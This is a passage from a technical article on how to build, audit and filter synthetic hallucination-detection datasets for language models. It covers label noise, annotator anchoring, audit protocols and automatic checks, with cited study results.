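| Chinese | 16.74 | 16.67 |
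| English | 12.14 | 11.05 |

The Chinese figures are almost the same, while the English hallucinated text has a perplexity about 10% higher. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the edits do not create visibly unnatural text. The comparison makes it unlikely that the edits left most passages clumsy or garbled. But part of the English gap could come from the false facts themselves, because a model with some knowledge would assign them a lower probability even in perfect prose.

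Similar average perplexity does not rule out other traces. Some edited passages could be much more surprising than clean ones and others much less, and the differences would cancel out. Small differences can also matter when a detector sees both halves of a pair. If every edited passage were 1% more surprising than its original, the averages would be nearly equal, but choosing the less surprising version would always give the right answer. HaluCheck's smaller test set avoids this by never including both halves. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure length or favourite phrases. HaluEval's long false answers are fluent English, so a fluency check would be a poor way to detect their telltale length.

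### Matching the style and the author

When a generator writes a whole answer, the dataset builder can ask it to imitate clean answers. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) tried this on three collections of dialogue in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*. Claude 3 Sonnet read batches of clean replies, described features such as length and tone, and condensed the descriptions into a short list. Six generators then received the list as guidelines for writing hallucinated replies.

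The hallucinated replies moved 7% to 12% closer to the clean ones, averaged over three measures of distance between the two classes. Detection became only slightly harder. Averaged over detectors trained on different versions of the data, F1 was 0.917 on replies written without the guidelines and 0.908 on replies written with them. Either the detectors had made little use of style, or most of the difference in style remained, which is plausible because the distance shrank by only about a tenth.

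The next experiment suggests the detectors had learned features specific to particular generators. Their average F1 fell from 0.938 on replies from the generator that wrote their training data to 0.846 on replies from the other five. Three quarters of the samples were hallucinated, so flagging every reply would have scored 0.857 if F1 is calculated in the usual way. Training on a mixture of generators, with the same total number of samples, raised the score on unfamiliar generators to about 0.878. Some of the original drop may be due to differences in the generators' errors rather than their style.

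Qiu and colleagues saw a similar problem after fine-tuning two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck. Both models improved on HaluCheck's own test set and on outside Chinese text, but got worse on outside English text and agent trajectories. The outside English text consisted of HaluEval's questions with newly generated false answers, so the models got worse even on another synthetic dataset.

Another option is to have one model write both classes. HaluCheck's question-answering prompts ask for a correct response and a hallucinated one to the same question, which removes the difference in authorship found in HaluEval. Qiu and colleagues do not measure how well this hides which instruction the model was following, and the model may still write in more detail when it is inventing something. It may also add errors to the correct response, a risk with any rewriting.

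### Baselines that see only the answer

A builder can test for remaining traces by training a classifier on the answers alone, without the question or the evidence. The simplest classifier uses only answer length. A bag-of-words model adds vocabulary, and a fine-tuned language model can pick up subtler patterns. The training and test answers should come from different questions, so that the classifier cannot rely on memorised answers.

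If a baseline that cannot see the evidence scores nearly as well as the full detector, the detector's score does little to show that it compares answers with the evidence. Simple baselines, such as a length rule, are the easiest to interpret because they cannot draw on outside facts. A language model, by contrast, may have learned that Anthony Eden was never a Labour politician, and could legitimately reject "Labour Party" if the answer mentioned Eden. A length rule still would not necessarily have an AUC of 0.5, since length carries some information in organic answers. For short factual questions, an AUC near 0.7 would be unremarkable, but one near 0.96 would not. A low score rules out only the traces that the baseline can use.

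The samples that a baseline gets wrong also make a harder test. By Friel and Sanyal's percentages, HaluEval's 10,000 question-answering pairs should include about 1,000 correct answers of 25 characters or more and 500 hallucinated answers shorter than that. A detector that relied on length would fail on nearly all of them. Someone would have to check those 1,500 labels first, because a short answer labelled hallucinated may be correct.

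## What wrong labels do to training and test scores

Wrong labels can harm a detector's training and make its test scores inaccurate. The effect on each depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

### Random flips and clustered errors

Suppose the 1,100 wrong labels in the audited dataset had fallen at random. Every clean text would then have the same 15.8% chance of carrying the label "hallucinated", and every text with a hallucination the same 4.7% chance of carrying the label "faithful". If *p* is the true probability that a certain kind of text contains a hallucination, the share of such texts labelled hallucinated is

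$$\tilde p=0.158(1-p)+0.953p=0.158+0.795p$$

A detector trained on these labels learns *p̃* instead of *p*, so it gives an obvious hallucination 95% and an obviously clean text 16%. It still ranks texts in the right order, because *p̃* rises whenever *p* does. A cut-off of 50% on *p̃* corresponds to 43% on *p*, so the verdict changes only for texts whose *p* is between 43% and 50%. If the two flip rates were equal, no verdicts would change.

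Random flips also slow learning, because they weaken every clue. If a fraction *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, the difference a telltale phrase makes to the labels is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. A detector then needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many samples to pick out a weak clue, which is about twice as many at 15% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

Clustered errors, unlike random ones, can teach the detector to make the same mistakes. Suppose 750 of the 900 failed injections came from a prompt for subtle exaggerations, the kind of prompt that failed 46% of the time in LibreEval. These failures are accurate sentences with an emphatic word, such as "The museum owns an impressive 4,000 clocks". If the samples labelled faithful contain another 250 sentences like this, 75% of all the accurate emphatic sentences are labelled "hallucinated", and the detector learns to flag them. More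 data of the same kind would only reinforce this. If the errors were random, only about 16% of these sentences would have the wrong label, and the detector would learn to pass them.

A test set with the same errors would reward this mistake:

| Detector | Agreement with assigned labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads perfectly | 89% | 100% |
| Reads perfectly, but flags accurate emphatic sentences | 94% | 90% |

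A judge's labels can be just as lopsided, as GPT-5.4's were when Valjakka and colleagues gave it the faithfulness prompt. A detector trained on such labels to find factual errors would probably learn to flag extra details that are true.

### Random and rule-based noise in text classification

Experiments on other kinds of text show how much random label noise a language model can tolerate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three models to tell positive reviews from negative ones with some of the training labels flipped.

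| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by at most four points, while flipping 40% left Qwen2 not far above guessing. The individual figures are less reliable than this pattern. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, and when the same study corrupted the answers in a question-answering dataset, Llama-2 scored 52 at 30% noise but 74 at 40%. These jumps suggest that scores vary considerably by chance between training runs.

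*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared random flips with errors made by a rule. It tested BERT, a much smaller language model that was then a standard choice for classifying text. On IMDB film reviews, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 92.1%. On AG-News, which sorts news into four topics, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 85.5% when 70% of the labels were wrong. BERT could still classify most articles correctly because the wrong labels were spread over three topics, which left the right label the most common.

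The rule-based labels were for news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages. A program used word lists to assign topics, for example labelling a headline "Africa" if it named an African country. This is a form of weak supervision, which replaces human labels with cheap automatic ones.

| Headlines | Wrong labels | Accuracy, clean training labels | Accuracy, rule-based training labels |
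|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% |
| Hausa | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% |

To find the reason, Zhu and colleagues examined the loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits each sample's label. With random flips, the wrongly labelled samples had a clearly higher loss when training stopped. Even with 70% of AG-News mislabelled, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC above 0.90. The separation was much weaker with the rule-based labels. BERT can fit a random flip only by memorising that sample, because the flip follows no pattern, but it can learn the word lists behind the rule-based labels as easily as the real topics.

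However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. The Yorùbá and Hausa training sets had only 1,340 and 2,045 headlines, against 108,000 articles for AG-News, and noise of any kind does more harm when the dataset is small. In Hausa, the wrong labels also outnumbered the right ones among headlines labelled "Nigeria", and most models would fail to learn the right label from such data. Flipping the same share of the Hausa labels at random would have been a fairer test.

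### Training on noisy labels in TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues carried the question over to hallucination detection. They released TRIVIA+ with four sets of deliberately noisy labels alongside the human ones:

- **Weak supervision:** a language model labels each answer.
- **Dissenting worker:** one or more annotators are picked at random, and all their labels that differ from the final ones are used.
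- **Dissenting label:** individual labels that differ from the final ones are used, whoever gave them.
- **Random flips:** labels are reversed at random.

The first three produce sample-dependent noise.

Three detectors then learned from the noisy labels. One was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The other two were versions of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge. The few-shot judge had three examples added to its prompt, all of which the plain judge had got wrong. Chen and colleagues made the prompt-optimised judge by running the few-shot prompt through a tool that rewrites prompts. They tested every detector against the human labels.

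| Training labels | Few-shot judge, F1 | Prompt-optimised judge, F1 | Fine-tuned model, F1 | Fine-tuned model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Weak supervision | – | – | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting worker | 0.692 | 0.675 | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting label | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.687 | 0.656 | 0.631 | 73.2% |

The two judges barely changed, even though choosing examples that the judge got wrong tends to pick out bad labels. If 15% of the labels were flipped at random, about a third of the judge's apparent mistakes would be label errors, so on average one of the three examples would be mislabeled. A prompted judge's ability to detect hallucinations comes mostly from its earlier training, and three examples can do little to alter that.

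Noise lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 by two to three points. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that sample-dependent noise, as opposed to random noise, significantly hinders detection, but in their results they report no significant difference between the two. Random flips lowered F1 the most but did not lower accuracy, while the sample-dependent schemes lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.3 points.

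The published scores also imply that different label changes led to different kinds of mistake. Trained on human labels, the model caught 77% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 30% of the clean answers. After random flips, it caught about 66% and wrongly flagged 23%. After the other three schemes, it caught as many hallucinations as with human labels but wrongly flagged 34% to 37% of the clean answers, which is consistent with a shifted decision boundary. But the test set has only about 420 clean answers out of 645, so the rise from 30% to 34% is about 17 answers.

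The noise levels differ too. Chen and colleagues put all four at 15%, but about 25% of the model-made labels were wrong (74.9% accuracy). These labels nevertheless did the least damage to F1. One likely reason is that the judge that produced them had an F1 of 0.694 on TRIVIA+, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model reached even with human labels.

The experiment may understate the harm in practice. Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned model's cut-off to maximise F1 on the test set, which can compensate for a detector that has learned to flag too much or too little. A builder with only noisy labels could not choose the cut-off this way. LoRA may also have reduced the harm, since *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which methods of this kind were less affected by label noise than retraining the whole model.

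### Training on filtered and unfiltered data

None of the TRIVIA+ noise comes from failed injections, because all the answers are organic. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the situation of someone building a synthetic dataset. It started with 52,000 public samples, many of them written by language models, each with a document and a claim about it. For the first stage of training, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think judged the claims and explained its verdicts, and Si and colleagues discarded any sample whose verdict differed from the dataset's label. Two more filters removed unhelpful explanations and samples that added little variety, which left 28,000 samples.

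They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on 12 sets of claims whose labels other researchers had cleaned. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful claims.

| Training data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All three filters | 86.4 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 |
| No filters | 81.2 |

Filtering removed nearly half the data, and the detector improved by five points. The label filter accounts for up to three of those points, but that gain does not measure the effect of wrong labels. When DeepSeek and the dataset disagreed, Si and colleagues assumed that DeepSeek was wrong. In some cases it must have been, so the filter also removed correctly labelled but difficult samples. If a disputed sample stays in, the detector learns from reasoning that supports one verdict followed by a label that gives the other. Removing that contradiction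 could help even if every label were correct.

Neither study isolates the effect of failed injections. That would require training two detectors on the same synthetic texts, one with the assigned labels and one with content labels from human readers, and testing both on organic errors. The closest evidence is the paraphrasing experiment by Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, but it concerned missed hallucinations.

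### Scoring a detector against wrong labels

Wrong labels in a test set leave the detector as it was but change its score. If *A* is its true accuracy, *e* the share of wrong labels and *A<sub>e</sub>* its accuracy on the mislabelled texts alone, its measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{measured}}=A+e(1-2A_e)$$

A detector is marked wrong on each mislabelled text it judges correctly, and right on each one it misjudges. Its score is therefore lower than it would be with correct labels if it judges more than half of the mislabelled texts correctly, and higher if it misjudges more than half.

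Chen and colleagues used each noisy label set to test detectors trained on human labels. The few-shot judge's entry in the last column is calculated from the formula, assuming that 25% of the model-made labels and 15% of the others are wrong.

| Test labels | F1 | Measured accuracy | Implied accuracy on mislabelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.692 | 73.8% | – |
| Weak supervision | 0.929 | 93.0% | 12% |
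| Dissenting worker | 0.682 | 71.6% | 57% |
| Dissenting label | 0.636 | 68.4% | 68% |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 65.6% | 77% |

The jump from 0.692 to 0.929 comes from shared errors. The model-made labels were made with the same prompt as the plain Claude judge and had the same 74.9% accuracy on TRIVIA+, so they were almost certainly that judge's outputs. The few-shot judge is the same model with the same prompt and three examples, so its 0.929 measures how often two versions of one judge agree.

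If the few-shot judge and the model-made labels had been wrong independently of each other, they would have agreed on only about 62% of the answers. The figures imply that both were wrong on the same 22% of answers, which accounts for roughly 85% of the judge's errors. Someone who had only the model-made labels would conclude that the judge needed little more work, even though it misjudged more than a quarter of the answers.

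Shared errors also change which detector looks best. The prompt-optimised judge was the least accurate of the five detectors on the human labels, at 71.8%, but scored 91.3% on the model-made labels. A method that checks whether several sampled answers agree was the most accurate on the human labels, at 75.7%, and scored 74.7% on the model-made ones.

On the model-made labels, the fine-tuned model's F1 rose from 0.663 to 0.708, but its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.5%. The Claude judge marked nearly half the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% in the human labels. F1 tends to rise when the positive class is larger, so it helps to look at accuracy as well.

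Random flips, by contrast, fall mostly on answers that a reasonably good detector gets right, so they lower its score. When they affect both classes equally, they also shrink the gap between detectors without changing their order. With 15% of labels flipped, detectors with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 78% and 71%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators dissent mostly on hard answers, where detectors make errors in both directions that cancel out. This fits the dissenting-worker labels, since a detector's score changes little if it does little better than guessing on the mislabelled answers. It fits the dissenting-label set less well, because those labels lowered the F1 of all five detectors by three to six points. That drop suggests that many of the answers were hard for an annotator but not for the detectors.

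### Bias that a detector and its labels share

A detector can make the same errors as its labels even if the two don't come from the same model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the result for AUC. If the label errors are independent of the detector's scores, they pull its AUC towards 0.5 but don't favour any method over another. If the errors are correlated with the scores, the AUC can come out too high or too low.

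The pull towards 0.5 is easy to calculate when the errors are random. With 18% of one assigned class and 4% of the other wrong, as in the audited dataset,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-0.18-0.04)(\text{AUC}-0.5)$$

A true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.81, and even a perfect detector would reach only 0.89.

Santilli and colleagues studied label errors that correlate with answer length. They scored eight detection methods on answers from four models to questions from four datasets, and labelled the answers in seven ways. Counting an answer's words or characters was competitive when the labels came from measures of shared wording such as ROUGE-L. These measures tend to mark long answers wrong, so length scored well by predicting the labelling mistakes. When a language model judged the answers instead, length came last.

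On this evidence, Santilli and colleagues recommend judges for labelling. They warn that using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector could inflate the detector's score, but they expect the effect to be limited because judges are rarely wrong. That may hold for the short answers to factual questions that they tested. On TRIVIA+, which has long passages, the judge was wrong a quarter of the time, and the inflation was 19 points of accuracy.

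Some tasks avoid the problem because nobody has to judge the text. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program compares a number or letter with the right answer and the response's length doesn't affect the comparison. But the program also marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in it. If that happens more often with long responses, a detector that relies on length will again score higher by predicting the grader's mistakes.

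## How to run a human audit

The number and direction of the mistakes readers make in an audit depend on what they see alongside the text, what evidence they may consult, how many of them read each sample, and who settles disagreements.

### Showing annotators the existing label

Arize ran two tests of LibreEval's labels with annotators from Labelbox, a data-labelling company. Each test used 100 samples that the three-model council had already labelled. In the first, annotators saw the council's label and explanation along with the question, passage and answer. Their instructions included a warning that the council could be wrong. In the second, annotators received new samples with the same instructions but no label or explanation. Arize's staff then reviewed the samples and decided who had been right.

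| | Label shown | Label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed with the council | 96% | 81% |
| Annotators were right | 93% | 85% |
| Council was right | 94% | 92% |

With yes-or-no labels, exactly one side is right whenever the two disagree, so these figures also reveal how far the mistakes overlapped. When the label was hidden, the council made 8 mistakes, and the annotators gave the right answer on 6 of them. When the label was shown, the council made 6 mistakes, and the annotators corrected only 1 or 2. (The second count is approximate because the three published percentages for that test can't all be exact for 100 samples.)

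Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, would produce this pattern. An annotator who sees "factual" next to an answer may look for reasons to accept it, and here the council's explanation contained some.

Seeing the label also reduced the annotators' mistakes from about 15 to 7, because the council was usually right. Showing the label therefore helps someone who wants accurate labels cheaply, but it undermines an audit, whose purpose is to find the wrong ones. In the invented dataset, readers who overturned only a quarter of the wrong labels would find 9 of the 36 failed injections and report a failure rate of 4.5% instead of 18%.

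Hidden-label results also need checking. The annotators were wrong in 13 of the 19 disagreements in the second test, so the disagreement rate was more than twice the council's 8% error rate.

The two tests used different samples, and the second may have been harder for people, although the council did about equally well on both. The fall in agreement from 96% to 81% is too large to attribute to sampling chance, but chance could explain the fall in the annotators' accuracy and the difference in how many of the council's mistakes they corrected. Another weakness is that the referees were Arize's staff, who had built the council, and the report doesn't say whether they knew the source of each label.

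Arize concluded that the council was more accurate than the annotators and left the human labels out of LibreEval's final labels. The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In the hidden-label test, the council was right in 13 of the disagreements and the annotators in 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six if both were equally accurate. Arize also reports 96.1% agreement between the council and annotators in a wider comparison on the English data. It doesn't say whether those annotators saw the council's labels, but the figure is almost the same as in the test where annotators did see them. If they did here too, the 96.1% agreement is weak evidence of the council's accuracy.

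### Showing annotators the original text

Annotators can often work out a hidden label from other information on the screen. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) describes a dataset of sentences from English, Arabic and Turkish Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4 inserted one error into each sentence: a wrong entity, a wrong relation or a wholly false statement. Two native speakers of each language then saw the original and edited sentences side by side and chose one of the three types, or 0 for no hallucination. They weren't told which type GPT-4 had been asked to insert, but they knew which sentence had been edited, and every edit was supposed to add a hallucination.

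Cohen's kappa was 0.719 for Arabic, 0.748 for English and 0.805 for Turkish. These are good figures for a choice among four labels, but they measure agreement about a change that both annotators could see. In one English example, the original sentence describes a man as the founder of the National Awakening Party, and the edited version changes the party to the Democratic Party of Japan. The change is obvious to anyone who sees both versions, but someone who saw only the edited one would have to know Indonesian politics or look the man up to find the error.

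HaluCheck's high validity figures have the same limitation, because its inspectors knew about the edits they were confirming. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent human baseline for detection, because checking the facts and tracing the agents' steps would take so much work.

Comparing the original and edited sentences is an efficient way to catch edits that leave the meaning unchanged, but it is much worse at catching edits that produce another true statement. The HalluVerse25 guidelines give the example of a man who "received the Science Award in 2018". The edited sentence says he won an Academy Award for acting in 2019. Annotators are supposed to mark it as wholly false, even though both sentences could be true of the same person.

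Annotators who compare versions also assume the original is true. In two of the three worked examples in GPT-4's prompt for entity errors, the "original" is already false. One of these originals says that Neil Armstrong was the first person to land on Mars.

Annotators also used the label 0 for bad grammar and for sentences with nothing to check. If GPT-4 extracted five sentences from each biography, as instructed, and none were lost for other reasons, the annotators rejected 19% of the English edits, 23% of the Arabic and 25% of the Turkish. These figures don't show how many of the rejected edits were failed injections. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) kept the side-by-side design and the shared 0 label in a larger dataset, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.83. They attribute the higher share of zeros in Turkish and Hindi largely to grammatical errors. A separate label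 for unusable text would have distinguished it from failed injections.

### What evidence annotators may consult

The evidence annotators may use has to match the criterion they are labelling for. Chen and colleagues labelled TRIVIA+ for faithfulness, so their annotators judged each sentence of an answer against the supplied article. They could look up general terms, but not facts about particular people, events or dates. In one example from their guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, but the article mentions only "Docter". The correct label is "not mentioned", even though a web search would confirm his job. If an answer repeats a well-known mistake from the article, the label is "supported". Paraphrases and simple calculations from the article also count as supported.

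LibreEval's instructions were less clear. They told annotators to look for "false information", but also defined a hallucination as anything "not based on the reference text". An annotator who knew that an unsupported detail was true could have defended either label. This ambiguity may explain some of the 19 disagreements.

Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator search the web to check whether names, dates and citations were real. Without seeing Claude's labels, the annotator agreed with 42 of the 50 (84%), so the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Only one person checked each span, and Obeso and colleagues don't report that anyone settled the eight disagreements, so some of them may be the annotator's mistakes.

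As Obeso and colleagues point out, this audit covered only phrases that Claude had already marked, so it could not detect hallucinations that Claude had missed. They therefore also planted errors of their own. An audit of a synthetic dataset has the same limitation if it covers only the recorded spans, or only the samples labelled hallucinated.

### How many people should read each sample

One reader is often not enough, even after training. Chen and colleagues put 18 fluent English speakers through two rounds of training, with feedback on systematic mistakes. Afterward, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time. When two agreed on a label, it was correct 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long articles made the task unusually hard.

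The 89% is slightly low. If two people each answer a yes-or-no question with 77% accuracy and make their mistakes independently, the answers they agree on should be right 92% of the time. TRIVIA+ offered four labels, which should raise that figure further because two people who are both wrong can choose different wrong labels. The annotators therefore probably made some of the same mistakes, as people do when a passage is confusing.

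For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues had two people label each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two did. This saves effort on easy sentences, but nobody rechecks a sentence when the first two people make the same mistake. For the remaining two thirds, three people labelled every sample. On samples with three votes, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was only 0.46.

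An answer was then labelled unfaithful if the majority vote marked even one of its sentences as contradicted or not mentioned. This rule is sensible, but it magnifies mistakes. If voting gets each sentence of a clean five-sentence answer right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the answer will be labelled clean only 77% of the time, because all five sentences have to pass. Long answers that failed on a single sentence are therefore worth rereading.

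### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

A majority vote treats every annotator as equally reliable. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each one is without needing any correct answers to compare them with. It starts with provisional labels, often the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional ones to estimate how often that person catches a hallucination and how often they flag a clean text.
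2. Recalculate the probability that each text contains a hallucination, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate.

The process stops when the estimates no longer change. Suppose three annotators, Asha, Ben and Carl, label a set of texts, half of which contain hallucinations. Asha is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carl only 60%, but nobody knows this. The difference looks small at first, because Asha matches the majority on 82% of texts and the other two on 76% each. With enough texts, repeating the two steps moves the estimates to 90% and 60%.

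Now suppose Asha says that a text contains a hallucination, while Ben and Carl say it is clean. The model compares how likely these three votes are in each case:

$$P(\text{hallucinated}\mid\text{votes})=\frac{0.5\times0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.5\times0.9\times0.4\times0.4+0.5\times0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=\frac{0.072}{0.090}=0.8$$

A majority vote would call the text clean, but the model gives an 80% chance that it contains a hallucination.

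The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, given the true label. If all three saw the assigned label and tended to follow it, they would agree on its errors, which would inflate the model's estimates of their accuracy. The model also needs at least three annotators, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong unless some correct answers are known. Chen and colleagues used the model only to drop several weak annotators after the first round, and took the final labels from majority votes.

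### Errors that readers overlook

Careful readers can miss a lot, as the human labels in RAGTruth, the collection of organic answers, show. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated 2,675 answers from RAGTruth's test set and changed the annotations on 1,546 of them. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no hallucinations, and the new annotations mark at least one.

The 676 figure is more useful for yes-or-no labels. About a quarter of all the answers went from clean to hallucinated. The other 870 already had at least one marked phrase, so many may only have gained or lost phrases.

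Many of the additions are small, and a tired reader could easily miss them. One article describes an illness that affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in all, and the answer changes this to "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another answer changes the name "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe".

A language model compared its own judgments with the original annotations and flagged the answers where they differed. Two members of the team then reviewed each flagged answer independently and discussed their disagreements. The new labels are therefore human decisions, but they cover only the answers the model flagged. The other 1,129 kept their old annotations after a check of 70 found them more than 98% accurate. If that means one error in 70, the true error rate could still be nearly 8%, or about 85 answers.

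The reviewers may also have been anchored by the model's verdict. Yu and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers saw it, but anyone reviewing a flagged answer knew that the model had rejected the original annotation. The paper gives 1,546 as both the number of flagged answers and the number whose annotations changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed the annotation of every flagged answer. Those annotations might all have been wrong, but mixing in a few unflagged answers at random would have shown whether the reviewers were too ready to make changes.

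Yu and colleagues then used the new labels to test their own detector, which also relies on a language model. It caught 89% of the hallucinated answers and 83% of the hallucinated summaries. On RAGTruth++, an earlier re-annotation of 408 answers and summaries from the same test set, it caught only 72%. The new labels could favour the kinds of error a language model detects, but the two sets cover different samples, so the comparison is weak evidence of bias. RAGTruth++ does support the main finding, because its two annotators worked independently and the number of marked phrases rose from 86 to 865.

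If a reader misses a planted error, the sample looks like a failed injection, so the audit overstates the failure rate. In the invented dataset, a reader who overlooked one real error in ten would add 16 false cases to the 36 failed injections and report a rate of 26% instead of 18%. In the faithful class, overlooking errors would hide unlabeled hallucinations and make the labels look more accurate than they are. Readers therefore need some help finding errors, but only after they have recorded what they found alone.

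### A protocol for a small team

Three people could audit 400 samples, 200 from each assigned class, with two of them reading everything and the third settling disputes.

1. Write down the criterion and the permitted evidence, with examples of borderline cases, and practise on samples outside the audit. The results from Valjakka and colleagues are strong evidence that the criterion changes the labels. How long to practise is a matter of judgement. The HalluVerse25 annotators had 45 minutes of training, and the TRIVIA+ annotators had two rounds with feedback.

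2. Shuffle the two classes together and hide the assigned label, the requested type of error and the original version of any edited text. LibreEval's tests support hiding the label, though they are small. No experiment described here tests the effect of hiding the original, but showing it gives the label away.

3. Have the third person add about 20 texts with planted errors, which don't count towards the error rate. The share that the readers find gives a rough idea of how much they overlook. Obeso and colleagues tested Claude this way. Testing people the same way is a judgement, as is the number 20, and organic errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

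4. Have both readers label every text separately, marking the words they object to and the evidence they relied on. TRIVIA+ supports using a second reader. Give them separate codes for "unclear" and "unusable", because HalluVerse25 shows how much information a shared code loses.

5. Let the third person decide the disagreements without seeing the assigned label or knowing who gave which answer. That person should also reread a random tenth of the texts on which the readers agreed. Agreed labels in TRIVIA+ were still wrong about one time in nine, but the choice of a tenth is arbitrary.

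6. Save the results, and only then show the readers what they may have missed. For a text labelled hallucinated in which they found nothing, this is the recorded edit, if there is one. For a text they passed in the faithful class, it is a list of phrases that a judge finds suspicious. They should change a label only if they can point to the error. The RAGTruth re-annotations are good evidence that readers need this second look, but nobody has measured how much anchoring it brings back. The team should therefore publish the error rates from before and after this step.

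Having two people read the same 400 samples takes about 133 hours in total at ten minutes per sample, the time the FAVA project reported for marking up one response, though short answers take much less. A team that can't spare 133 hours can have one person read every sample and a second person read a random third, as Valjakka and colleagues did. The overlap still shows how often two readers disagree, but the first reader's mistakes on the other two thirds will stay in the results.

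## Automatic checks before training

An audit of 400 samples gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, but it leaves nearly all the wrong ones in the dataset. To remove them, builders run automatic checks on every sample and discard or repair those that fail. These checks range from simple comparisons of two strings to more demanding ones that run a program.

### Rules that confirm the text changed

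A rule can check whether the generator changed anything. *CECOR* (2026), which describes a way to create false claims for training error-correction systems, discards any claim that is identical to the original, too short or too long. For HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues used rules to confirm that the output followed the required format, that the original and altered fields corresponded, and that each hallucinated sample had a factual partner.

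Without such checks, a failure in generation can lead to a false finding. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment in which judges compared a factual answer with a hallucinated one. The step that generated the hallucinated answers had failed without any warning, and in the faulty data one judge's accuracy appeared to fall by 32 points between languages. The drop was not real, but it persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500, and a further experiment seemed to confirm it.

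Ballı then planted a similar fault in a small dataset made by editing correct answers. A plain comparison of each false answer with the correct one caught every case. This works for edited data because an unchanged string proves that the edit failed. It works less well when the generator writes a whole answer. "The Ashby Clock Museum first opened to the public in 1931" differs from the stored answer "1931" but is just as true. A rule that searched for "1931" in the new answer would catch this mislabelled example, but it would also reject "in 1913, not 1931", which is a real error.

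Builders can also write rules for faults they have already seen. In *MedHal* (2025), a dataset of medical hallucinations, the generator sometimes produced faulty samples by restating its task in the answer. The builders noticed this while reading samples and removed every statement containing words such as "question", "answer" or "statement". Obeso and colleagues found that Claude occasionally marked an error in words that were not in the text, such as a claim that Accel Partners had invested $5 million in Facebook. They discarded any marked phrase that did not match the text exactly.

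None of these rules can tell that "an old granary" is a correct rewording of "a former grain store", while "a disused church" is an error.

### Entailment tests that reject paraphrases

An entailment test uses a model to decide whether one statement follows from another. For *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a study of hallucination detection with web search results, language models wrote one genuine answer and two hallucinated answers to each question, one with a minor error and the other with a major error. A question stayed in the dataset only if GPT-4 and Llama-3.1 both found that neither hallucinated answer entailed the genuine one. *CECOR* uses a stricter test and keeps a claim only if it contradicts the original evidence.

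Suppose the correct answer is "The museum closes on Mondays", and the passage also says it closes on Christmas Day. The table shows what each test would do with four invented answers, all labelled hallucinated, if the entailment model made no mistakes.

| Answer | Hallucination, by faithfulness? | Keep if it does not entail the correct answer | Keep if the passage contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
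| The museum does not open on Mondays | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| The museum closes on Christmas Day | No | Kept, wrongly | Rejected |
| The museum stays open on Mondays | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| The museum closes on Mondays for cleaning | Yes | Rejected, wrongly | Rejected, wrongly |

Comparing answers with each other keeps the Christmas Day answer, because that test doesn't use the passage. Both tests discard the last answer, which repeats the correct one and adds a reason that the passage neither supports nor contradicts. A builder who wants faithfulness labels could instead keep every answer that the passage does not entail, which gives the right result in all four cases. That rule would be too loose for labels of factual correctness, since the museum may really close for cleaning.

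Entailment models also make mistakes. The model that Valjakka and colleagues tested would have accepted nearly all of their factually clean answers as hallucinations.

### A second model as the reader

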